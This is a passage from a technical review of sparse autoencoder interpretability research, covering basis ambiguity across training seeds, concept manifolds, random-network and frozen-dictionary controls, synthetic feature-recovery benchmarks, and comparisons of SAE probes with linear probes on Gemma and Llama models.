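Both descriptions are exact and use two numbers. Infinitely many other pairs of axes would work too. Such a set of axes is called a basis. Basis ambiguity means the data give no reason to prefer one basis over another.

Sparsity can determine the axes if most points lie along a few lines, since axes along those lines need only one active latent per point. If the points are spread evenly in all directions, sparsity doesn't help. An SAE's latents can't be negative, so it needs at least three directions to cover a plane. Suppose one run places them at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another at 60°, 180° and 300°. The two dictionaries are rotated copies of each other, so they have the same reconstruction error and sparsity on evenly spread points. But the nearest latents are 60° apart, a similarity of 0.5. None of them match by the usual threshold of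 0.7, although both runs have found the same plane.

Song and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. The condition is that no two different combinations of at most k latents add up to the same vector. If the activations are such combinations, with enough variety, then any two dictionaries that meet the condition and reconstruct the activations perfectly with k active latents can differ only in the order and scale of their latents. A plane containing several features breaks the condition, as the two descriptions of (2, 1) show.

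Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether basis ambiguity could produce instability like that seen in GPT-2. They generated 32-dimensional artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the 20 features in the plane had a reappearance probability of about 0.25, although separate runs found similar subspaces for them.

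The evidence from GPT-2 itself is less direct. The researchers measured the effective rank of each group of latents, roughly the number of dimensions their directions spread over. It was 59% to 65% of the 768 available dimensions for unstable latents and about 80% for stable ones. The main dimensions of one run's unstable latents also captured other runs' unstable latents nearly as well as those runs' own main dimensions did.

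These subspaces are "low-rank" only by comparison. They spread over 450 to 500 dimensions, and any two subspaces that large would overlap heavily by chance. A linear classifier provides more convincing evidence. When trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one run, it worked almost as well on another run, with an F1 score of around 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every latent as unstable. Unstable latents therefore occupy a recognisable region of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues say that this supports basis ambiguity as a mechanism but doesn't prove that it causes every unstable latent.

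### Circles and curves

Some features may need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. The paper calls a feature irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be two independent features, but the two coordinates of a point on a circle are not independent, because knowing one narrows the other to two values. Experiments that altered the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use them to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

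An SAE has no natural way to represent a circle. Two or three latents can span its plane, but then most points need two active latents. The sparsity penalty favours using more latents, each covering one stretch of the circle. If only one latent may fire at a time, four evenly spaced latents leave 18% of the squared length of the points unexplained, eight leave 5% and sixteen leave 1.3%, and adding more always reduces the error further. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), ReLU SAEs trained on a circle slightly reduced their loss by "tiling" the circle with more latents.

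The data don't determine where the tiles start on the circle, because rotating all of them by the same angle changes every latent but not the loss. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that this explains part of the disagreement between seeds. A manifold here is a curve or curved surface on which a concept's values lie.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways for an SAE to represent a manifold:

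- In **compact capture**, a small fixed group of latents acts as a set of axes for the whole shape.
- In **shattering**, each latent covers its own region, with almost no overlap.
- In **dilution**, many latents cover overlapping regions, and no small group accounts for the whole.

In a study by the interpretability company Goodfire, researchers trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and found dilution, meaning that reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than it had dimensions. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit and so fired for one year in every ten, while others carried information about the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's May 2026 summary of the study, gives the example of temperature, where a latent for cold weather fires at one end of the curve and a latent for extreme heat fires at the other. These descriptions of the two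 latents are accurate, but they don't reveal that the model has a temperature scale.

Firing patterns can sometimes show which latents belong together. Latents that divide up a curve rarely fire together, and Bhalla and colleagues used such dependencies to group them. Their method recovered the temperature and colour manifolds and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping by cosine similarity worked badly, because latents for distant parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. The researchers consider grouping by firing patterns a workaround, since latents with overlapping roles blur those patterns.

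A simple circle probably explains little of the disagreement between seeds. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°. If two runs each cover a circle with eight evenly spaced latents, every latent has a partner within 22.5°. That is a similarity of at least 0.92, well above the 0.7 threshold. Large mismatches require very few latents, different numbers of latents in the two runs, or a structure with more dimensions, where directions have more room to differ.

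Language models may not represent the days of the week as a continuous circle. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B steadily around the circle. The model's behaviour changed little near each day and rapidly between days. They also looked for text that would put an activation between two days. Mentioning a time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of an hour by less than 0.02 hours.

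Seven separate points would have a natural sparse description, with one latent for each day, which could lead an SAE with enough latents to learn the same seven directions in every training run. Gupta and colleagues did not test concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, and the tiling argument could still hold for those.

### The effect of training data

Seeds might also disagree simply because researchers stop training too early. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, using the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. The results for Gemma 2 2B were:

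| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

A latent has the "same partner" if the encoder and decoder matchings both pair it with the same latent in the other run. It is "shared" if both similarities also exceed 0.7. The similarity requirement matters because the matchings can agree on unrelated latents, as they did in pairing one for medical topics with one for mathematical expressions and code.

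Reconstruction converged much earlier than the latents did. At 5 million tokens, the BatchTopK SAEs' loss recovered was on average 0.007 below the reference, although 2.2% of the latents in the SAE shown above were shared. Qwen3 8B and Pythia 160M showed the same pattern. Their BatchTopK SAEs shared between 1% and 2% of latents at 5 million tokens, and 18% and 15% respectively at 50 million. A researcher who stops training when reconstruction levels off will therefore stop long before the latents have settled.

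This experiment compares SAEs with different amounts of training, so it doesn't measure how well two equally trained SAEs with different seeds agree. The SAEs may also have used the same seed. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights. Shared starting weights can make dictionaries look more alike. Paulo and Belrose raise this concern about a study that matched latents across layers in Gemma Scope, because Google DeepMind used one seed for all the SAEs in that collection.

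Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the data grow, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data will approach the same latents as one trained on all of it. The proof requires that training get close to the best possible loss and that the best solution be unique apart from the order of the latents. Basis ambiguity violates the second condition, so unlimited data would not remove the ambiguity.

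Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, 20 times as many as Ghosh's reference. The unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share was still rising, but more and more slowly.

### Noise, ambiguity or too little training

Too little training explains much of the disagreement between runs at small training budgets, but the plateau at 8% suggests that it can't explain all the disagreement. Latents that reappear in only some runs might still converge with more data.

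Most unstable latents are probably not pure noise, since they occupy a recognisable region and many have clear descriptions, but some may be. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, built new dictionaries from the remaining latents and trained them briefly. A dictionary of the least reproducible latents reconstructed activations worse than an SAE trained equally briefly from random weights. But when they trained a dictionary of the most reproducible latents a little further, some of its latents moved towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that these directions help reconstruction.

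Ambiguity is the best-supported explanation for the remaining differences between runs. Besides learning different axes for the same subspace, runs may learn different subsets of the model's features when the dictionary is too small to hold them all. For example, a model could have separate features for hundreds of word beginnings, and one run might learn "Tro" where another learns "wr". This would fit the recovery principle, under which small dictionaries are guaranteed to find only the most common features.

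Widening the dictionaries does not always make separate training runs agree more. In layer 4 of GPT-2, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% when the width rose from 16,384 to 65,536, but in layer 7 of Pythia 160M, the share rose from 6% to 47%. Extra latents can evidently create new ambiguity as well as make room for missing features.

A safety team could train several SAEs and pool their latents. A dictionary of the most reproducible latents explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and performed about as well on four SAEBench metrics. But selecting for reproducibility tends to discard rare latents. Keeping every latent avoids this, but the list was still growing after nine runs.

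Reproducible latents can also be wrong. In the TopK SAEs above, allowing fewer active latents made the dictionary more stable, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that latents mix several features when L0, the average number of active latents per input, is too low.

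## Controls with random networks and random dictionaries

A dictionary can be reproducible and still be wrong, and it can score well for reasons unrelated to the model's own features. Researchers check for the second problem with a null model, a control from which they have removed the property they want to measure. If the control scores about as well as the original, a high score on that metric is not evidence of the property.

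Suppose 90% of dictionaries that contain a model's features pass some test, and so do 30% of those that don't. Someone who considers the two kinds equally common should be 75% confident that a dictionary that passes contains the features. If 88% of those without the features pass, that confidence should be only 51%. Researchers need to run the control to tell which case they are in.

A control can randomize either the language model or the SAE. A language model with random weights has no learned features for an SAE to find. An SAE with random parts can't learn much about a language model's features, even if they exist.

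### SAEs on language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, compares five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
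- a model with random weights throughout, drawn so that each weight matrix keeps the mean and variance it had after training
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input
- the model at "step 0", with the weights it had before training began
- a noise control, which is the trained model with fresh random noise in place of the embedding every time a token appears, so that a word never has the same vector twice

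The SAEs were TopK, with 32 active latents per token and 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B write the descriptions and act as the judge. The judge saw passages with some tokens marked and decided whether the latent fired on those tokens. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a correct marking above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

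On Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the three randomised models overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. On measures of reconstruction, the randomised models were also usually closer to the trained model than to the noise control. Loss recovered was uninformative because a random model predicts text badly with or without an SAE.

The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with ten times as much training data and with different widths and sparsity levels, and the pattern held. They also trained a deliberately poor SAE on Pythia 1B, with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active at a time. Its explained variance and loss recovered were clearly worse than those of the standard SAE, but its auto-interpretability scores were similar, so the scores did not distinguish a poor SAE from a standard one, just as they had not distinguished a random model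 from a trained one.

### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues expected the random models to produce simpler latents, and they tested this by measuring how many different tokens each latent fires on. They took the passages on which a latent fired most strongly and calculated the share pₜ of its total activation that fell on each token t. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0. One that divides its activation equally among four tokens has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39.

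In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models, it was usually lower and didn't rise in this way, so most of their latents responded to only one or a few tokens.

The printed examples from Pythia 6.9B illustrate the difference. In the step-0 model, a latent in layer 12 fired on "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. In the random model with trained embeddings, a latent in layer 28 fired on the fragment "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". A latent in layer 8 of the trained model fired on "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic development agencies. But the trained model also had simple latents, such as one in layer 0 that fired on "Security".

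High entropy doesn't prove that a latent is abstract. The noise control also had high entropy, because its latents fired on arbitrary mixtures of tokens that no description could capture. Entropy is more useful when combined with the score for how well a latent matches its description. In the randomised models, latents that fired on a wider range of tokens tended to have worse descriptions. Only the trained model had a group of latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. This group isn't visible in the average score, because a latent for a single word can score as highly as one for an abstract idea.

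### Where the structure comes from

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for these results. The first is that text already has sparse structure and a random network passes it on. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz, where z is a list of variables that are mostly zero and the columns of D are their directions. A random layer that multiplies by a matrix W produces

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

Multiplying by W changes the directions from D to WD, but the same few variables are active. If "cat", "dog" and "sat" start at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1) moves them to (2, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0.8). Each word still has its own direction, which an SAE can learn. This is even easier in a transformer, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it.

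The second explanation is that random networks make their inputs sparser, or even create sparse structure where there was none. To test this, the researchers generated artificial data with 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions, along with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, and passed both through a small random network. SAEs needed far fewer active latents to describe the artificial data than the noise before the network, but the difference was much smaller afterward, which suggests that the network's outputs were fairly sparse whatever the input. Word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network.

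Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more. The entropy results seem to fit the first better, since an SAE would find latents for single tokens if the network merely passed on its input. The noise control also supports the first explanation. It keeps the trained weights and removes only the consistent vector for each token, and the scores still fall to chance.

Under either explanation, a random network does have a direction for "papers", and the latent describes it correctly. But we can't infer from the latent's good score that the model learned the direction in training or computes something with it, because text is full of sparse patterns that people have words for, and an SAE can find them in any network that preserves them.

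### Tests that do separate trained and random models

Earlier results seemed to show that SAEs pass this kind of control. Bricken and colleagues compared trained and random one-layer transformers and found that auto-interpretability scores distinguished the two well. Heap and colleagues found something similar with Pythia 70M, at the small end of their range, where the randomised models had relatively low scores. The gap narrowed as the models grew.

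One possible reason is the width of the dictionaries. At 64 latents per dimension, the SAE for Pythia 70M has about 33,000 latents, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. The SAE for Pythia 6.9B has about 262,000, enough for every token to have its own latent. If this is right, the control becomes harder to outperform as dictionaries grow, so good results from small models are weak evidence about the large models that a safety inspector would care about.

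In a 2024 study by Karvonen, Wright and others, SAEs also extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that chess is unlike language. They argue that sparse structure in text lines up with concepts because a word such as "serendipitous" is rare and has a meaning of its own, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

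This explanation of the difference is also useful for designing a better test. The position of the pieces depends on the whole game so far and can't be read from any single move in the transcript, so a network that only passes on its input tokens can't do well. A similar metric for language models would need to use concepts that a reader can't identify from one word.

Another option is to measure how latents depend on one another. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on the input of a block of neurons and another on its output. They then calculated how much each active output latent changes when an active input latent changes slightly. With 32 latents active on each side, each token has 32 × 32 = 1,024 such numbers, which form a matrix called the Jacobian. If most are close to zero, each output latent depends on only a few input latents.

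Farnik and colleagues found that more Jacobian entries were close to zero in the trained Pythia models they tested than in models with random weights. The difference was modest for ordinary SAEs but much larger when they added a loss term that rewards a sparse Jacobian. Auto-interpretability scores hardly changed, so Jacobian sparsity captures something that the descriptions miss. They call the finding preliminary, and it covers only single blocks of neurons. Beating a random network is also only a minimum requirement, since a latent can reflect something learned in training without being a variable the model uses.

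Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers reportedly accepted the results but thought the auto-interpretability pipeline used for scoring partly explained them. This account comes from a commenter who summarised their replies in the discussion thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, which compares the result to the brain scan of a dead salmon.

The printed examples give this some support. The pipeline described the "lat" latent as "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts", which misses the pattern. But a better pipeline would raise the scores of such latents and make the random model look more interpretable, because the fragment "lat" is very easy to describe. Better descriptions would fix this problem only if the score also accounted for how simple each description is.

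### Recovering known features

Artificial data allow a more direct test because the researchers choose the features. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each data point was a sum of about 20 of these directions, with varying strengths. They trained four types of SAE on these data, each with the correct width (3,200 latents) and L0 (20).

In the first version of the data, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

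In the second version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The direction of this result agrees with the recovery principle, but a lack of space can't explain such a large shortfall, because the dictionary had room for every feature.

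TopK succeeded on the first version, so the data contained enough information to find the features. The other SAEs reconstructed the data well but learned the wrong directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's fixed limit on active features for each data point leaves less room for such solutions. TopK's advantage is a little surprising, because the number of active features varied from point to point, by about 4 or 5 either side of 20, and BatchTopK should handle that better. The advantage may also be specific to these data, since on Gemma 2 2B, SAEs with frozen random parts did about as well against TopK as against the other types.

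Features in the test also interfere heavily with one another. In 100 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in absolute value. When 20 features are active, the other 19 together shift the reading of any one by about √19 × 0.1, or 0.44, compared with a typical strength of 1. Nobody knows whether features in real activations interfere this much. Real features are also not independent, and Korznikov and colleagues name the test's lack of correlations as a limitation.

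*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Most of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of each parent is active at once. The features are also correlated, and some are active far more often than others. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models are presumably also too narrow to represent every feature.

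Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for the feature it matched best. The Matryoshka SAE did best, with an average F1 score of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.97, so the information needed for better detection was available. Every feature in this test is a direction, so a wrong theory of how the data represent features can't explain the SAEs' failures. The narrow width explains some of them, since it encourages latents to mix features.

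Matching Pursuit SAEs showed the gap between reconstruction and recovery especially clearly. They choose latents one at a time, each time picking the one that best fits what is still unexplained. They reconstructed the data best but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso crowded the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well, evidently because their more flexible encoder exploited accidental overlaps between directions.

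Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAE types on this benchmark. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. All four types explained at least 77% of the variance. Matryoshka ranked last here, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked it first.

The two groups trained their SAEs with different settings and measured recovery differently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso averaged over one-to-one pairs, so their score does not penalize a narrow dictionary for features it has no room to represent. The figure of 7% to 9% therefore applies to one set-up and is not an estimate for SAEs on real language models. Despite these differences, both groups found high explained variance alongside poor recovery.

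When the true features are known, researchers can also run a positive control, which a good metric should score highly. Chanin built a perfect SAE for the same benchmark, with the true directions as its decoder and the true activations as its latents. On spurious correlation removal (SCR) at its usual setting, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than this one, so a higher SCR score doesn't reliably indicate a better dictionary.

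Sparse probing did much better. Across the 35 trained SAEs, its scores tended to rise with the true quality of the dictionary. For concepts that combined a feature the SAE had room for with one it didn't, the rank correlation between the two was 0.82 when probes used 16 latents. But on the easiest tasks, which involved one feature each, nearly all the trained SAEs scored above 0.99, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing can therefore help rank dictionaries but greatly overstate their quality.

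### Freezing parts of the SAE

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they had fixed some of the weights at random values. They used layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, with 32 latents per dimension and 500 million training tokens. There were three controls:

- The **frozen decoder** keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns when each latent should fire.
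- The **frozen encoder** has random encoder directions, so training can change only the firing thresholds and the decoder.
- The **soft-frozen decoder** starts with random directions and may move them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder learns freely.

The results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, at an L0 of 160, were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Sparse probing, 5 latents | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
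|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The auto-interpretability score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

According to the paper's abstract, the controls match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen decoder. No single control came that close on every evaluation. The frozen decoder did much worse at causal editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did worse at sparse probing.

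### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than it sounds. A direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,u$$

where s is the random start and u is a perpendicular direction that training can choose. The squared lengths of the two parts are 0.64 and 0.36, so training can determine 36% of the direction's squared length.

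A random starting direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, with a typical similarity of 0.02. Training can raise this to about 0.6 with a good choice of u. The main "starts with S" latent in the first-letter experiment, which came from a fully trained SAE, also had a similarity of about 0.6 to its probe.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that any soft-frozen latent can point exactly at a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the soft-frozen SAE's good scores must come from combining nearly random directions. But a latent doesn't have to point exactly at a feature to be useful, so the calculation doesn't rule out that these SAEs learned an approximate version of the ordinary dictionary.

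Tests with stricter limits answer part of this objection. With a required similarity of 0.95, training controls only about 10% of each decoder direction's squared length. Explained variance fell to 0.691, but sparse probing was still 0.637 and causal editing 0.681, so these two metrics tolerate large errors in the directions. However, the fully frozen decoder scored only 0.554 on causal editing, so most of the improvement over it came from the small learned part. Even at 0.95, a latent can reach a similarity of about 0.3 to a chosen feature, about 15 times the typical value for random directions.

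An observation about early training motivated the soft-frozen control. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most decoder directions had barely moved. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs may get most of their performance from small adjustments to random directions. But measurements that early can't show where the directions end up, and Ghosh and colleagues found that latents keep changing long after reconstruction has levelled off.

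### What a random dictionary achieves by chance

The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner control. Its explained variance reached 0.570 partly because its random directions came from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they point more often where activations vary most. With directions drawn uniformly, its explained variance was 0.43.

Simple geometry predicts nearly the same number. Take any activation vector in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions and a dictionary of 73,728 random directions:

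1. The similarity between a random direction and the activation has a standard deviation of 1/√2,304, or about 0.021.
2. The best 160 of the 73,728 directions lie about 3.15 standard deviations above zero on average, for a mean similarity of 0.066.
3. The sum of these 160 directions extends 160 × 0.066 = 10.5 along the activation. Its squared length is about 160 + 160 × 159 × 0.066², or 270.
4. A suitably scaled copy of this sum therefore explains 10.5²/270, or about 41%, of the activation's squared length.

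The same calculation for Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 directions in 4,096 dimensions, gives 30%, and the measured value was 27%. A wide enough random dictionary can explain a good part of any vector because some of its directions happen to point roughly the same way as the vector. An explained variance of 0.4 on Gemma is therefore unimpressive for an SAE of this size. The fully trained SAE reaches 0.85, far above that, so training does capture something about the activations that random directions don't.

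The other metrics also need a baseline. On sparse probing, guessing scores 0.5. With one latent, the fully trained SAE scores 0.22 above that and the frozen encoder scores 0.14 above it, about 60% of the trained SAE's gain. This is still a large gain for random encoder directions. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will track a concept by chance.

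The causal editing score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is therefore close to no effect, while the fully trained SAE's 0.720 is a real effect. On layer 19 of Gemma, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored only 0.512 and the controls scored between 0.491 and 0.509. All of these are close to the score for changing nothing, so their agreement isn't evidence that random dictionaries can edit facts. The same is true of the Llama results, which were between 0.48 and 0.53.

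The soft-frozen decoder's success on layer 12 is harder to dismiss. It may be partly due to the test, which trains a mask to choose which latents to transfer. A trained mask can select many imperfect latents that work well together, even if none of them represents the fact on its own.

Each metric also needs a control that removes what it measures. Auto-interpretability and sparse probing depend on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. A frozen decoder leaves the encoder free to learn, so it is a weak control for both. The frozen encoder is a better control, and it did clearly worse on auto-interpretability. About 30% of its latents still scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5, which is enough for a researcher to collect an impressive set of examples from an SAE whose encoder directions are random.

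With three training runs of each, the differences between the fully trained SAEs and the controls were statistically significant in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Three runs are too few to detect a small difference, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the fully trained SAEs and the controls were equally good.

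### What the controls refute

A metric that can't distinguish a real dictionary from a control is flawed, but its failure doesn't show that the dictionary is meaningless. Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. both present their results as criticism of the metrics, and neither group claims that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

The evidence is strongest against average auto-interpretability scores. They didn't distinguish trained from random models at the model sizes that matter most, and they barely changed when the SAE was poor or its decoder was soft-frozen. A high average means many latents have firing patterns that are easy to describe, which is useful to know but doesn't show where the patterns come from.

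Explained variance remains a useful measure of fit, since no control matched the corresponding trained SAE on it. But the artificial data show that an SAE can fit well and still learn the wrong directions. Sparse probing and causal editing scores respond to real differences between dictionaries, but they mean little unless a researcher reports the control's score next to them. Korznikov and colleagues recommend reporting the control's score for every new type of SAE and interpreting the gap on each metric separately.

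The evidence against SAEs themselves comes from the artificial data, where the dictionary can be compared with the true features without relying on a doubtful metric. SAEs missed many features even when every assumption behind them held. We don't know how many they miss in a real language model, because the results depend heavily on the type of SAE, the training settings and how crowded the features are.

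The averages can't show whether a particular latent is a feature. A researcher could apply the same logic to a single latent by checking whether a randomised copy of the model has a latent that fires on the same tokens. If it does, the firing pattern is not evidence of anything the model learned. The trained model might still use the original latent's direction, since information about the most recent word is useful, but only an experiment on the model's computation could show whether it does.

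## Comparisons with linear probes

An SAE that beats its random controls may still be no better than a linear probe, a much simpler tool that learns to detect a concept directly from labelled activations. If an SAE's latents match the model's own concepts, they should make it easier to build a good classifier. Several groups tested whether they do in 2025.

### Why a few latents might help

An SAE computes its latents from the activations and loses some of their content, so it can't add information. Any advantage over a linear probe has to come from narrowing the choice of classifiers. A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights, one for each dimension of the residual stream. With 50 labelled examples, many settings of those weights fit the examples perfectly, and many of them rely on patterns that merely happen to accompany the concept.

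Suppose a model represents harmful intent with the direction (1, 0) and a final full stop with (0, 1). In the training data, every harmful prompt ends in a full stop and no harmless prompt does, so the activations are (1, 1) and (0, 0). A typical linear probe learns equal weights for the two directions, (0.5, 0.5). It then scores 0.5 on both a harmful prompt without a full stop, (1, 0), and a harmless one with a full stop, (0, 1), so it can't distinguish them. A probe that uses only a latent for harmful intent correctly scores them 1 and 0.

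The argument depends on picking the right latent. A latent for full stops fits the training data equally well, and a probe that used it would get both new prompts wrong.

### A test on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison, which covers 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. They range from easy ones, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The researchers ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the residual stream at the last token in layer 20, the layer where ordinary probes worked best.

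The SAE probes used three Gemma Scope dictionaries, with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. At each width, the SAE with the highest L0 was chosen because less sparse SAEs made better probes. The sparse probes were built in the usual way, by fitting a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) on 16 or 128 latents.

The baselines were five methods applied to the raw activations:

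- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the activations' principal components
- nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

The score was the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

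### Choosing a method without seeing the answers

Picking the best SAE probe and the best baseline on each dataset and counting the wins rewards luck. Suppose two methods both have a true AUC of 0.80, and each measured score has a random error of about 0.02. The higher of the two scores will average about 0.81, so adding the second method seems to improve the AUC even though it doesn't.

Kantamneni and colleagues instead measured what SAE probes would add for someone who already had the baselines. They call this the "quiver of arrows" approach:

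1. Train all the baselines and choose the one with the highest AUC on validation data, which are examples kept out of training.
2. Measure the chosen method's AUC on separate test data.
3. Add the SAE probes to the set of methods and repeat both steps.
4. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

If the best baseline scores 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87, the rule selects the SAE probe and the user's test score is 0.02 lower. The comparison therefore credits SAE probes only where a user could have known to choose them. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, the paper's first authors, wrote that SAE probes had seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but that validation scores didn't reliably predict those wins.

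The rule may be biased against SAEs, because adding several probes at once increases the chance of choosing one that did well on the validation data only by luck. But SAE probes also did worse than the baselines in direct comparisons.

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the selection rule picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. On Llama 3.1 8B, SAE probes again gave no reliable improvement, though they did clearly better on a few datasets.

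### Four harder conditions

This result was no surprise, since a linear probe with plenty of clean data has little need of help. The researchers expected SAEs to be more useful in four harder conditions:

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Comparison | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Baselines with and without SAE probes | No improvement |
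| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | Baselines with and without SAE probes | No improvement |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | SAE probe worse |
| Distribution shift | Test texts translated or otherwise altered, on 8 datasets | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | SAE probe worse |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so validation scores were a poor guide to the best method and a direct comparison was needed.

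The selection rule chose the SAE probes for as many as 40 datasets under some settings, partly because it broke ties in their favour. Ties were common when data were scarce, since several methods could classify a handful of examples perfectly.

When labelled data is scarce, a large dictionary also makes chance matches more likely. If each of 131,072 latents fired on a random half of all texts, about 128 of them would match the labels on ten examples perfectly by chance. Real latents are neither random nor that active, but a few examples still give little basis for choosing among so many.

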